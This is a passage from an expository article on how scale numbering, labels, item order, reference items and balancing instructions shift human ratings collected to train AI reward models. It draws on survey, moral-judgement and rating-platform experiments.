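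The anomaly depends on whether the same people rate both acts. In a between-rater comparison, one group rates the prank, another rates the war crime, and the researcher compares the two averages. In a within-rater comparison, each person rates both. Chituc reports that the rating scales showed the war crime to be worse only in the within-rater comparison, where both acts shared a context. Recruiting more people for the between-rater comparison wouldn't help, because people who judge the prank by the standards of pranks will still give it a high rating.

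Developers make between-rater comparisons whenever they pool ratings from different people. If one annotator scores an answer about pancakes and another scores an answer about tax law, a reward model fitted to both scores treats them as points on a single scale. This is less of a problem when each person scores several answers to the same prompt, as PRISM's participants did at the start of a conversation. The differences between those scores come from one person and one context, though the level of the scores may still depend on the prompt.

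Raters can also differ in how strongly they feel everything, which makes their ratings even harder to compare. Chituc gives the example of supertasters, people for whom all tastes are more intense. A taste they call "very strong" is more intense than one other people call "very strong", so the difference between the two groups disappears on a 10-point scale. Taste researchers developed the general Labeled Magnitude Scale (gLMS) to recover it. Chituc and his co-workers tried the gLMS on anger. They twice replicated a reported sex difference with a standard 10-point scale, but it reliably vanished with the gLMS, in a sample large enough to detect a very small effect. The standard scale may therefore have produced a false difference in anger.

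### Does it matter which item comes first?

Giving both items to the same rater removes the mismatch between imagined sets, but the order of the items then affects the ratings. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged moral transgressions of different severity. People who judged the milder transgression first readily condemned the worse one more, but those who judged the worse one first separated the two less and often condemned the milder act as strongly as the plainly worse one.

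Range-frequency theory doesn't predict this asymmetry, because two items have the same range and the same ranks in either order. The proposed explanation is that rating an act as less bad can look like making light of it, and people don't want to seem like the kind of person who would do that. Consistent with this, the asymmetry was larger for judgements that reflect on a person's moral character and for transgressions that seemed especially important to condemn. Observers' judgements of other people's character followed a similar pattern, so raters may have good reason to worry about appearing lenient.

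This would mean that annotators who grade harmful output score a rude remark more harshly after a death threat than before one. The effect should matter less when they rate a clumsy robot arm, since calling one dropped cup less serious than another doesn't make anyone look immoral.

Tan, Anderson and Basu's *Is an eye truly for an eye* reports four preregistered experiments in which 1,617 people compared two agents whose acts were similar but differed in size. For the same difference in size, people saw a larger gap in the agents' moral responsibility when the acts were good than when they were bad. On a bipolar scale, each step on the bad side would therefore cover a larger difference between acts than a step on the good side, at least for moral questions.

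Order also matters in tasks with no moral content. When people rate tones or lengths on a scale, each response tends to shift toward the item just before it (assimilation) and away from earlier items (contrast). The icon study also shows an order effect, although McDougall and colleagues give it little attention. In the last block, two groups rated the same 60 middling icons. One group had started with the highest icons and the other with the lowest, but by then both had seen the full range. Their ratings still differed significantly for appeal, concreteness and semantic distance.

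Familiarity also changes ratings, but more slowly. McDougall and colleagues cite work by Forsythe and others in which complex icons came to seem simpler as people got to know them. Annotators who read one model's answers for weeks could get used to its recurring patterns in the same way.

### Do fixed reference items help?

The obvious remedy is to show every rater the same fixed reference item, ideally with a stated place on the scale. In magnitude estimation, a method from the study of the senses, the researcher gives a benchmark a number, say 10, and raters score other items relative to it, so an item that seems twice as intense gets 20. When Chituc, Crockett and Scholl used this method with an explicit moral benchmark, the nonsensical results disappeared. According to Chituc, people then rated the war crime as clearly worse whether they judged the two acts together or separately.

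They also applied the method to a recent study of moral luck, the tendency to judge people by outcomes they couldn't control. When they replaced the rating scale with magnitude estimation, they reached essentially the opposite conclusion.

This is good evidence for magnitude estimation as a whole, but the method usually makes two changes. It adds a benchmark, and it removes the scale's upper limit, so someone who has already given the prank a high number can still rate the war crime ten times higher. A developer who adds a benchmark to a 0-to-10 scale makes only the first change.

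The icon study comes closer to that case because its scale stayed bounded throughout. People who rated 60 appealing icons and then moved on to unappealing ones lowered their ratings almost at once, and those who saw the unappealing icons first raised theirs after the switch. Once people had seen both kinds, their ratings distinguished the two. McDougall and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the items of interest with others that cover a wide range. But some differences remained in the last block, which suggests that seeing the full variety once doesn't give everyone the same scale.

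Range-frequency theory offers a reason. The item worth 60 was rated 65 in the first set and 22.5 in the second. If the second rater also sees the first set's worst item, worth 10, as a reference, both raters have the same range and the second rater's rating rises to 48. This shrinks the gap from 43 points to 17. The remaining gap comes from rank, because most of the second rater's items are still better than the item worth 60. If the second rater sees the items worth 10, 20 and 30 as references, the rating rises to 56.

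On this account, one bad example and one good one at the start of a session at best fix the range. Three poor answers followed by five hundred strong ones will have almost no effect on the ranks, even if the rater remembers them. Reference items should have more effect if they recur throughout the session and cover the middle of the scale as well as the ends. The severity experiments are also a reason to start with the mildest example of harmful content, since raters who begin with the worst may hesitate to score later items much lower.

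Whoever picks the reference items decides what counts as a 5, so a badly chosen example will shift every rater the same way. The items also need to suit the material, since a reference joke gives raters little help in scoring a legal summary. HelpSteer's annotators received a version of this remedy in their detailed criteria and worked examples, but the experiments described here tested it on icons and moral judgements, not on people training AI.

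### Ratings of a weak model and a stronger one

Developers often collect ratings in rounds. People rate the outputs of one model, the developers train a better one, and people rate its outputs too. Suppose the first set in the worked example came from the earlier model and the second from the better one.

The outputs' average value rose from 44 to 76, but their average rating rose only from 44 to 51. A developer who tracked progress by ratings would miss most of the improvement.

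Pooling the two rounds causes a worse problem. The early model's answer worth 30 got a rating of 36, while the later model's answer worth 60 got 22.5. A reward model fitted to both rounds would learn to score the worse answer higher, even though each rater put every answer in the right order.

Raters may also redefine what counts as a fault. In the colour experiments, people changed which items they called "blue" when blue items became more or less common. If the same happens with errors, annotators will start to mark answers down for small mistakes as a model makes fewer serious ones, and the share of answers they call "bad" will fall more slowly than the share that are real failures.

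All of this is inferred from other rating tasks, since none of these experiments had people rate successive versions of an AI system. The COACH researchers note that trainers stop praising routine actions, which hints at the same effect. A good move that has become common no longer beats many of the others, so range-frequency theory would predict a lower rating for it. But trainers might also stop because the action has been learned. The shift in ratings should be smallest where a clear fact determines the score. Telling raters to balance their ratings around the midpoint would make the shift worse, because it asks them to do deliberately what people in the icon study did without being told.

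A developer can measure the shift by mixing a sample of the old model's outputs, unmarked, into the new batch. If answers that once averaged 65 now average 40, raters are using the scale differently, and the size of the drop gives a starting point for rescaling the other ratings. The old outputs should also reduce the shift, because they widen the set that raters see. Twenty old answers in a batch of a thousand would be enough to estimate a large shift but would hardly change the ranks of the other answers.

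## How do numbers, labels and wording change the ratings?

Developers can only partly control what raters compare an item with, but they fully control the scale and the question. Changing the scale or the question can move the average rating by almost a fifth of the scale's length or by almost nothing, depending on what changes. Most of the experiments were run in surveys and on a website where clients rate freelancers. People who train AI may react differently, since many of them rate hundreds of items on the same scale and can get used to it.

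### One ladder, two sets of numbers

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Each person saw a card with a ladder of eleven steps, running from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. Some cards numbered the steps from 0 to 10, and the others from −5 to +5.

*Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) compares answers on two ladders with the same number of steps, one numbered 0 to 10 and the other −5 to 5. On the first ladder, 34% of people chose a step between 0 and 5, but only 13% chose one of the same steps on the second, where they were numbered −5 to 0. The share who chose the middle step fell from 20% to 9%. With both ladders counted from 0 to 10, the average answer was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

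Schwarz and colleagues think people use the numbers to work out what the words mean. "Not at all successful" can describe someone who has had no notable successes or someone who has failed. If the lowest rating is 0, the label seems to mean an absence of success. If the lowest rating is −5, the absence of success seems to belong at 0, and the negative ratings seem to be for failures. Someone who has done all right, with no triumphs or disasters, might therefore choose 5 on the scale that starts at 0 and +2 on the scale that starts at −5.

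So a developer can't convert ratings from the first ladder to the second by subtracting 5. That would give the people who saw the first ladder an average of 1.4, but the people who saw the second averaged 2.3.

People's dislike of giving themselves a negative number doesn't easily explain why negative numbers on a scale raise ratings. Schwarz and colleagues tested this explanation with 101 students, who filled in a questionnaire about success in life and childhood happiness. Half answered about themselves and half about their parents. The negative numbers raised both sets of ratings by about the same amount.

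In a third experiment, 22 students drew conclusions from another person's answers. If the person had rated their satisfaction with their health as −4 on the scale from −5 to +5, the students guessed an average of 2.2 visits to the doctor in the past month. If the person had chosen the same step on the 0-to-10 scale, a rating of 1, the students guessed an average of 1.0 visits. The sample is tiny, but the students were judging someone else's answers, so they had no reason to protect their own image.

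To estimate how far people reinterpreted the scale, suppose everyone who saw the second ladder took 0 to mean "no success" and compressed their answers into the upper half. Someone who would have answered *r* on the first ladder would then answer *r*/2 on the second, which is 5 + *r*/2 when the steps are counted from 0 at the bottom.

| Question | Average, 0 to 10 | Prediction if everyone reinterpreted the scale | Average, −5 to +5 (counted from 0) |
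|---|---|---|---|
| Own success (adults) | 6.4 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Own success (students) | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Parents' success (students) | 7.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Own happy childhood (students) | 6.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Parents' happy childhood (students) | 5.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

The students' averages moved most of the way to the prediction, and the adults' average moved half of the way. One possibility is that about half of the adults reinterpreted the scale and the rest ignored the numbers. That mixture would have an average of about 7.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. The percentages that Schwarz and colleagues publish for each step give 7.3 and 1.6. (They report a standard deviation of only 0.56, but their own percentages can't produce it.)

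If this is right, negative numbers create a new difference between raters. A rater who ignores the numbers would give an unremarkable robot clip a 0, while one who uses negative ratings only for failures would give it +2 or +3.

### When do negative numbers matter less?

The effect extends beyond questions about the rater's own life. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, a later study of 299 telephone interviews and 138 mail surveys, replicated it with ratings of six politicians.

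Negative numbers often have a smaller effect than they did on the German ladders, where they raised the share of answers above the midpoint by 22 percentage points, from 63% to 85%. In *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, Sangster, Willits and colleagues compared a scale from −3 to +3 with one from 1 to 7 in 24 questionnaire experiments. In seven of them, students or university staff rated their university as a place to get an education. The share of answers above the midpoint was higher with negative numbers in all seven, but only by 5 to 9 percentage points.

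Sangster and colleagues suspect that the picture of a ladder made the German effect larger. The labels may also have contributed. Their scale ran from "very undesirable" to "very desirable", so the words already showed that the bottom was the opposite of the top, and the numbers could add little to that.

Neither explanation fits a British experiment in which 2,165 people said how much more power the country's advertising regulator should have. The numbering made almost no difference, even though these people saw a ladder and, for some of them, the bottom label was the ambiguous "not given any more power".

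Sangster and colleagues also report one case in which the effect seemed to reverse. They asked final-year students whether their degree was taking longer or shorter than expected, with "much longer" at the low end of the scale. According to the text, 51% said "longer" when the scale had negative numbers, compared with 39% when it didn't. But the table puts these percentages above the midpoint, which would mean "shorter". If the table is right, the students avoided negative numbers, as other respondents did.

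The numbers on a scale also affect how often people choose the midpoint. When farmers in Montana rated changes to the cattle industry from "very harmful" to "very beneficial", those who grew crops and kept no cattle often chose the midpoint, and more often when it was numbered 0 than when it was numbered 4. Zero is a natural way to say "no effect". A developer who puts 0 in the middle may therefore get some zeros that mean "this doesn't apply" and others that mean "neither good nor bad".

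These results suggest that some of the positivity bias in the cake-baking experiment may have come from the minus sign, because trainers had to give a negative number to criticise the robot. When NVIDIA's annotators compared two answers, a negative number only meant that the first answer was better, so they had no similar reason to avoid it.

### Is 0 to 5 better than 0 to 100?

A wider range of numbers could help raters make finer distinctions, or it could give them more ways to disagree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included chatbot answers, news summaries, moral decisions and possibly toxic comments. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so someone who wanted to give 73 out of 100 could give 3.65 out of 5. They used the scales in random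 order, in sessions at least about a week apart.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items themselves. For the average of *k* raters it is

item variance / (item variance + (rater variance + noise variance) / *k*)

Here the rater variance comes from people who consistently rate high or low. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The published figures are for groups of raters, but the formula also gives the value for one rater, which matters to a developer who can afford only one rating per item.

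| Range | All twelve raters | One rater (calculated) | The six women | The six men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.933 | 0.904 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.932 | 0.836 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.920 | 0.898 |

The scale's range made little difference to the average of twelve raters. The difference looks larger for a single rater, with 0 to 10 the worst range, but nearly all of that came from the six men. One or two unusual raters could have caused it.

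The best range also varied with the task. For summaries, agreement rose from 0.930 on the shortest range to 0.963 on the longest. For the truthfulness of answers, it fell from 0.881 to 0.826. These figures can't show whether one range produces higher ratings than another, because agreement stays the same if all raters' scores rise by the same amount.

Survey researchers haven't settled the matter either, although they usually study the number of separate options. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) reviewed this literature and found studies favouring 5 to 7 points, 7 to 10, and 11, as well as several that found no difference. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the type of question. When scales ask people whether they agree with a statement, data quality stops improving after 5 points. When scales directly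 name the property being rated, with labels such as "good" and "bad", data quality seems to keep improving up to between 7 and 11 points.

The choice of range also causes problems for language models that act as judges. Li and colleagues had six models rate on the three ranges and measured how well each model agreed with itself. This self-agreement averaged 0.96 for moral decisions but only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. The models' average ratings agreed most with the students' on the 0-to-5 range (0.853) and least on the 0-to-10 range (0.805).

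*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested five newer models on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its range or the presence of negative numbers, moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average. About 20% of texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. Giving the models a detailed rubric didn't make their scores more stable. Toxicity scores changed most, especially when the scale had negative numbers. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it is unclear what a score of −5 would mean.

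### Words in place of numbers

The largest experiment on labels took place on an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and translation. Over nine years, the average public rating there had risen from below 4 stars to about 4.8, so ratings had become almost useless for telling freelancers apart.

Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, argue that people give mediocre work 5 stars without feeling dishonest because 5 stars has come to mean "fine". If the top option is labelled "best freelancer I've hired", a client who chooses it for a mediocre freelancer is plainly saying something untrue. Garg and Johari therefore expected clients to be more selective with options like that, particularly if several options were favourable, so that clients could be positive without choosing the top one.

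For 90 days in 2018, the site added one optional question to the form clients filled in after each job. Each client saw either one of six versions of the question, each with six possible answers, or no extra question. Feedback came from 66,755 clients. The averages below score answers from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Question | Answers, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How would you rate this freelancer overall? | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
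| How would you rate this freelancer overall? | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| How did this freelancer compare to your expectations? | From "much worse than I expected" to "beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |
| How does this freelancer compare to others you have hired? | From "worst freelancer I've hired" to "best freelancer I've hired" | 3.76 |
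| The same, plus "This will not impact the freelancer's score" | The same | 3.78 |
| How does this freelancer compare to others you have hired? | The same, in random order | 3.46 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the answer options differ. Replacing the numbers with words lowered the average rating by 0.94, or 19% of the scale. With numbers, 80.6% of the ratings were 5 out of 5. None of the versions with words had more than 35.8% of ratings in the top category.

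The scores could drop without clients becoming more critical, because "good" is the third of six options and counts as 2, while a client who thought the work was good would probably have given it 5 stars. The versions with words were more informative, since they better predicted whether a client would hire the freelancer again and correlated more strongly with other clients' ratings of the same person. Garg and Johari also found that these ratings didn't rise during the test, although 90 days is short compared with the nine years it took the old ratings to inflate.

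"Good" scores 2 on this scale, below the midpoint of 2.5, so a developer who copied the scale and treated every score below the midpoint as a failure would penalize good work.

AI judges can also be too generous when nobody defines the scores. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model trained to write educational web pages, with an AI judge providing the reward. Without descriptions of what an ordinary page or a good page looks like, the judge's scores clustered near the top, averaging above 0.84 out of 1 for one baseline model. This left little room to reward improvement. New instructions spread the scores out and brought the ranking closer to human ratings. The judge was still lenient, giving an average of 0.54 to 128 pages that people had rated 0.25 on average.

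Verbal labels may also weaken the effect of negative numbers. In four of the Montana questions, every point on the scale had a verbal label, and Sangster and colleagues found no significant difference between −3 to +3 and 1 to 7. They conclude that the labels cancelled the effect. But the questions themselves were also different. On all four, more than a quarter of farmers chose the harmful side, so they may have been less inclined to avoid it. A proper test would ask the same question with and without the labels.

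Most of the studies in DeCastellarnau's review found that labelling every point makes ratings more reliable, but two found the opposite. Full labelling also takes raters more effort and makes them less likely to choose the extremes and more likely to agree with a statement regardless of what it says.

### Letters, perfect tens and reversed scales

Some numbers and letters already have a meaning from school or everyday life. Courey and Lee (2021), in *A model-based examination of scale effects in student evaluations of teaching*, had the same people evaluate instructors and lectures on several scales. Ratings were mostly positive on every scale, but more so with letter grades than with numbers. A "C" probably sounds worse than the middle of a numeric scale, especially to students who get letter grades themselves.

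Courey and Lee then fitted a model that separates two effects a scale can have on ratings, shifting them up or down and compressing them so that people use the ends less. These effects resemble a rater's offset and gain, but they come from the scale. The model also predicts which rating on one scale is equivalent to a given rating on another, which a developer needs to know after changing scales mid-project.

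Another study of teaching evaluations, *Exploring end-point use and identifying predictors of overall ratings in student evaluations*, found that students used the ends of a 10-point letter-grade scale more often than the ends of a 7-point scale. The scales differed in both their labels and their number of points, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

The top number on a scale can have a meaning of its own. In a 2019 study summarised by The Society Pages, Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik suggest that a 10 out of 10 implies brilliance, and that students in male-dominated fields are less willing to see brilliance in a woman. The study of end-point use found that students across a large public university gave top ratings to female professors more often than to male ones. Both findings could be true because they cover different departments, but they show that it is hard to predict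 from the scale alone how bias will affect who gets a 10. Raters of AI answers might similarly withhold a 10 from answers that are correct but plain.

The direction of a scale also matters, though studies disagree about how much. Courey and Lee found that people used the ends of a scale less often when it ran in reverse. On the labour market, putting the answers in random order lowered the average from 3.76 to 3.46, probably because some clients chose an option without reading them all. DeCastellarnau writes that several studies found that it matters whether the positive or negative words come first, but the summary table in the same review has "no" for this feature. Putting the positive end first calls for caution, because there is evidence that people then answer faster, and a hurried rater may not read as far as the negative options.

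### Does the wording of the question matter?

Attribute framing means describing the same fact in favourable or unfavourable terms. In the standard example from consumer research, people rate minced beef more highly when the label says it is 75% lean than when it says 25% fat, though tasting the beef weakens the effect. By analogy, a robot's trainers should give higher ratings when their screen says "7 of 10 objects placed" than when it says "3 of 10 objects missed". The effect should be smaller for trainers who also watch the robot work than for those who only read a written summary. Both predictions are inferences from food ratings, so a developer would need to test them before relying on them.

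If raters treat "how good was this?" and "how bad was this?" as unipolar questions, reversing the numbers for one doesn't give the answer to the other. For example, a rater might give an unremarkable clip 3 out of 10 for how good it was and 1 out of 10 for how bad it was. A developer who subtracts the second rating from 10 to estimate the first would get 9 instead of 3. Sangster and colleagues similarly argue that being happy isn't simply the absence of sadness, and they suggest that separate scales for the two might work better than one scale with both at its ends.

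The closest experiments changed the label at the bottom of the scale without changing the question. In the British study of the advertising regulator, the bottom label was "given much less power" for some people and "not given any more power" for others. The first label, which named the opposite of more power, increased the share of people at the midpoint by about ten percentage points and reduced the share at the bottom by about six. This makes sense because someone who wanted no change belonged in the middle of the first scale and at the bottom of the second.

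Schwarz and colleagues found no significant difference between "unsuccessful" and "not so successful" in their student experiment, which they attribute to the phrases being equally ambiguous. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, because it spread only 101 students over eight versions of the questionnaire.

A third choice is how to describe the purpose of the ratings. Raters who believe they are handing out rewards and punishments may be kinder than raters who believe they are assessing quality. The closest test is the labour-market experiment, in which telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score changed the average from 3.76 to 3.78. The difference was not significant, even with more than 26,000 ratings for each version.

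That result is reassuring, but it covers only one way of changing the consequences. A short note in brackets is easy to overlook, and the clients were still judging a person they had worked with. Garg and Johari cite other evidence that consequences matter on such sites, where buyers may fear retaliation or feel obliged to return a favour. On the same kind of market, private feedback predicted later ratings better than public feedback. A robot can't retaliate, but trainers in the cake-baking study who wanted to encourage their robot still gave it extra praise. Telling trainers that each number "rewards" or "punishes" the robot might strengthen that urge. Comparing the two descriptions on the same recorded clips would test this.

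Firmer evidence supports asking about a quality directly, as in "how helpful is this answer?", instead of asking whether people agree with a statement such as "this answer is helpful". Agree-or-disagree questions encourage people to say yes, and DeCastellarnau found several studies in which direct questions gave better measurements.

### Which choices matter most?

The experiments measured different things, so any ranking is approximate. This one puts the largest effects first.

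| Design choice | Change in the ratings | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly favourable words instead of bare numbers | Average fell by 19% of the scale | One very large experiment with real clients |
| −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10 | Average rose by 9% to 19% of the scale | Replicated several times, but often smaller and once almost absent |
| Answers in random order | Average fell by 6% of the scale | One very large experiment; reviews disagree about order in general |
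| Naming the opposite at the bottom of the scale | About 10 percentage points more answers at the midpoint | One large survey |
| 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 | Agreement among twelve raters between 0.941 and 0.957 | One small study; the best range depends on the task |
| Saying that the rating has no consequences | Average rose by 0.4% of the scale, not significant | One very large experiment |

Letter grades would probably fall in the middle, since the direction of their effect is clearer than its size. Attribute framing, "how good" versus "how bad", and reward versus assessment are not in the table because the evidence for them comes from settings too different from collecting ratings for reward signals.

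The order would change for a developer who cares about something other than the average rating. Negative numbers raise the ratings but also leave part of the scale nearly empty. On the German ladder, only 4% of people chose a step below 0. Schwarz and colleagues therefore advise choosing the numbers with the expected answers in mind. For an early robot that fails most of the time, a scale from −5 to +5 gives raters five steps below 0 for telling bad attempts apart. For a chatbot whose answers are nearly all acceptable, those steps would go almost unused, and the developer would learn more from a scale with several grades of "good".

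## Does telling people to balance their ratings around the midpoint help?

Telling raters to spread their ratings evenly on both sides of the midpoint probably reduces crowding at the top of the scale and brings lenient and strict raters closer together. But when most of the work is good, it also forces raters to give some good work a low rating. For most purposes, it is safer to tell raters what the midpoint means and accept whatever spread results.

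The evidence on whether telling people to balance their ratings helps is indirect. No published experiment appears to have varied both the framing and an instruction to balance while people judged behaviour on a bounded continuous scale. In the closest studies, researchers trained people to rate job performance, examined how people interpret star ratings, or changed how people compared two clips of a simulated vehicle. The drawbacks of balancing are more certain than its benefits, because most of the drawbacks follow from arithmetic.

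### Three instructions that are easy to confuse

A developer worried about lopsided ratings might give any of these instructions:

- "Treat the midpoint as neutral." The rater gives the midpoint to anything that is neither good nor bad. If every answer is good, every rating belongs above the midpoint.
- "Use the whole range." The rater spreads the ratings out until they reach both ends of the scale. This changes the gain and may also move the neutral point.
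- "Give as many ratings above the midpoint as below it." The rater fills a quota, however good or bad the answers are.

Suppose someone rates ten chatbot answers on a scale from −10 to +10. The rater feels the answers are worth −6, −2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 0 is neutral, so two are bad and eight are at least acceptable. The table shows what happens if the rater follows each instruction exactly. It has two columns for balancing because a rater could balance either the average or the number of ratings on each side of the midpoint.

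| Felt value | Midpoint is neutral | Whole range | Ratings must average 0 | Half above 0, half below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 | −10 | −9.6 | Below |
| −2 | −2 | −4.7 | −5.6 | Below |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | −1.6 | Below |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.6 | Below |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.4 | Below |
| 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 1.4 | Above |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | Above |
| 7 | 7 | 7.3 | 3.4 | Above |
| 8 | 8 | 8.7 | 4.4 | Above |
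| 9 | 9 | 10 | 5.4 | Above |

The felt values average 3.6, so a rater who wants an average of 0 has to subtract 3.6 from each one. This gives negative ratings to two acceptable answers, whose felt values are 2 and 3. A rater who wants an even split has to rate five of the ten answers below 0. Only two deserve that, so three good answers get negative ratings.

The whole-range column looks harmless only because this batch happens to contain a very bad answer. Without the answer worth −6, the rater would give −10 to the answer worth −2, and the answers worth 2 and 3 would drop to −2.7 and −0.9. A rater can avoid this by stretching the ratings outward from 0 instead of automatically giving the batch's best and worst answers the extreme ratings. A developer who wants a wider spread should therefore tell raters that 0 means neutral and that the extremes are for the best and worst behaviour they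 can reasonably expect.

Some raters use much of the scale without being told to. In the card-game study, Georgiou and colleagues gave participants no guidance on how to choose their scores, but participants still used 7.33 of the ten available values on average. Individuals used from four to all ten values.

Researchers can also try to get people to use more of a scale by moving its labels. In *Spatiotemporal integration of contextual and sensory information within the cortical hierarchy*, Gim, Hong and colleagues (2024) had 59 people rate pain from heat on a semicircular scale. They put "moderate" 28% of the way along and "strong" at 60% so that participants would use the entire scale. They didn't compare this with other label positions, so the study doesn't show how well it works.

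Gim and colleagues also adjusted the heat for each person, aiming for pain levels between 30% and 70% of the scale. A developer could similarly balance the items instead of the ratings. If about half of the clips are good and half are bad, honest ratings will fall on both sides of the midpoint without a quota. But someone has to roughly judge the clips beforehand, and raters spend time on bad behaviour that a well-trained agent no longer produces.

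Instructions about the midpoint should also tell raters what else to do when they are unsure, or some will use the midpoint to mean "don't know". For example, the robot study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* let participants replay a clip as often as they liked and encouraged them to skip it if they weren't confident in their judgement.

### Where does "good" begin?

Research on star ratings suggests that many people don't treat the midpoint as neutral, so raters may need to be told that it is. Ocean, Vasundhara and Paricharak (*Binary Binning*, 2026) examined how people map ratings from 1 to 5 onto "positive" and "negative". When reviews above 3 counted as positive and reviews below 3 as negative, people thought a product was better if they saw its reviews labelled positive or negative than if they saw the stars. The two displays gave the same impression only when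 4 and 5 counted as positive and 1 to 3 as negative.

Suppose 60 of a product's 100 reviews give it 4 or 5 stars, 20 give it 3, and 20 give it 1 or 2. Leaving out the 3s makes 75% of the remaining reviews positive, while counting them as negative makes 60% of all the reviews positive. The 60% figure matches how people read the stars, which means they took a 3, the midpoint, as a bad review.

When Ocean and colleagues asked people to translate in the other direction, from positive and negative ratings to a five-point distribution, people ignored the skew unless a label on the scale defined 4 as neutral. This is encouraging for developers, since a single label changed how people used the scale. But the label put the neutral point where people already seemed to place it, and it may be harder to persuade them that 3 is neutral.

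Other studies put the boundary between positive and negative ratings elsewhere. Ocean (2023) estimated how much weight people give each star rating and put the turning point at 2 stars, with all higher ratings about equally positive. *Seeing Stars* proposes that people group 4s and 5s as positive and 1s and 2s as negative, which leaves 3 in between. The studies therefore disagree about whether a 3 is positive, negative or neither.

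In these studies people were mostly interpreting ratings that others had given. Online shoppers know that average ratings run high, and may read 3 stars as a warning for that reason alone. People who score a robot might not read the scale this way. The disagreement is still a good reason not to assume that the neutral point is the midpoint. A developer can estimate each rater's neutral point by asking for both a number and a good-or-bad judgement on a few dozen clips. If a rater calls most of the 6s bad and most of the 7s good, that rater's neutral point is about 6.5.

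Emphasizing the midpoint might also lead raters to pay more attention to which side of it an answer belongs on than to how far from it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes research by Matthew Fisher and others in which people tended to divide data into two groups at a midpoint and neglect how far each item was from it. Raters may do the same with their own judgements, but nobody seems to have tested this.

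### What balancing gains

Balancing helps most when raters would otherwise hit the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose the person who rated the ten answers has a positivity bias and adds 3 points to every rating. The answers worth 7, 8 and 9 then all get a 10, and the ratings no longer show which is best. If the same person makes the ratings average 0, the three answers get 3.4, 4.4 and 5.4, which keeps the differences between them.

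Balancing also makes raters' offsets more similar. In the earlier example, Raters A and B had the same opinion of three clips, but on a scale from 0 to 10, A rated them 3, 5 and 7 and B rated them 3, 7 and 10. If both centre their ratings on 5, A's stay the same and B's become 1, 5 and 9. They now give the neutral clip the same rating, and the top of the scale no longer limits B's rating of the best clip. B's ratings are still twice as spread out as A's, because balancing doesn't change the gain.

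Telling people to balance their ratings around the midpoint only works if both raters see equally good items. Suppose two people have exactly the same standards, but one gets the ten answers in the table and the other gets a batch that averages 5.5. An answer worth 5 will get +1.4 from the first person and −0.5 from the second, so the instruction creates a difference in offset that they didn't have before.

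Assigning answers at random reduces this problem, but raters need large batches. If two people each rate ten answers drawn at random from a pool like the one in the table, the averages they subtract typically differ by about 2 points. With a hundred answers each, the averages typically differ by about 0.6.

### Quotas for grading employees

Employers have a similar problem with managers who rate everyone excellent. Some use a forced distribution, which fixes the share of employees a manager must put in each grade, such as 20% at the top and 10% at the bottom. These quotas ensure that the grades are spread out, but a manager with ten good employees has to put one of them at the bottom. An even split around the midpoint is a forced distribution with two grades.

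The idea that ratings ought to centre on the midpoint is nearly a century old. According to Saal (1980), the word "lenient" seems to have entered this field in 1929, when Kneeland used it for raters who "rate well above the midpoint of the scales used". By that definition, raters can count as lenient simply because they were given a good batch. A person who reported the ten felt values exactly would be lenient, since those values average 3.6.

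The average score in the card game was near the midpoint only because the robot failed so often. If the robot had been right half the time and people had scored successes and failures as they did, the average would have been about 7.0 instead of 5.5. A developer who used the midpoint to test for leniency would have approved of these raters in the first case and corrected them in the second, though their standards were the same.

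Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested whether training people to avoid rating errors makes them more accurate. She randomly assigned 108 people to one of two kinds of training, to both, or to neither. Error training focused on common faults in ratings. Accuracy training introduced people to the rating scales and pointed out the specific behaviours they would have to judge. Everyone then rated videotaped performances for which Pulakos had established "true scores".

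Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo, the tendency to let an overall impression affect ratings of separate qualities, but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

Pulakos draws on earlier researchers' explanation that training focused on the pattern of ratings may simply teach people to produce a different pattern, with lower averages and more variation. If the people being rated are good at their jobs, the original high ratings were correct and the new pattern is less accurate. Trainees may also guess which pattern the trainer hopes to see.

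Telling raters to balance their ratings is more like error training, because it concerns how the ratings should look. Explaining what neutral means and what to watch for is closer to accuracy training. On that comparison, Pulakos's results favour explaining the scale, and they suggest that closer attention can reduce leniency as a by-product. Error training doesn't impose a quota, though. A strict quota would have lowered the ratings, but it's unclear whether it would have made them more accurate.

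### The zero moves as the learner improves

Balancing ratings around the midpoint does more harm as training improves the answers. Suppose people rate ten answers in each of three rounds and always make their ratings average 0. Training first removes the two bad answers and then most of the mediocre ones.

| Round | Felt values | Average felt value | Rating of an answer worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
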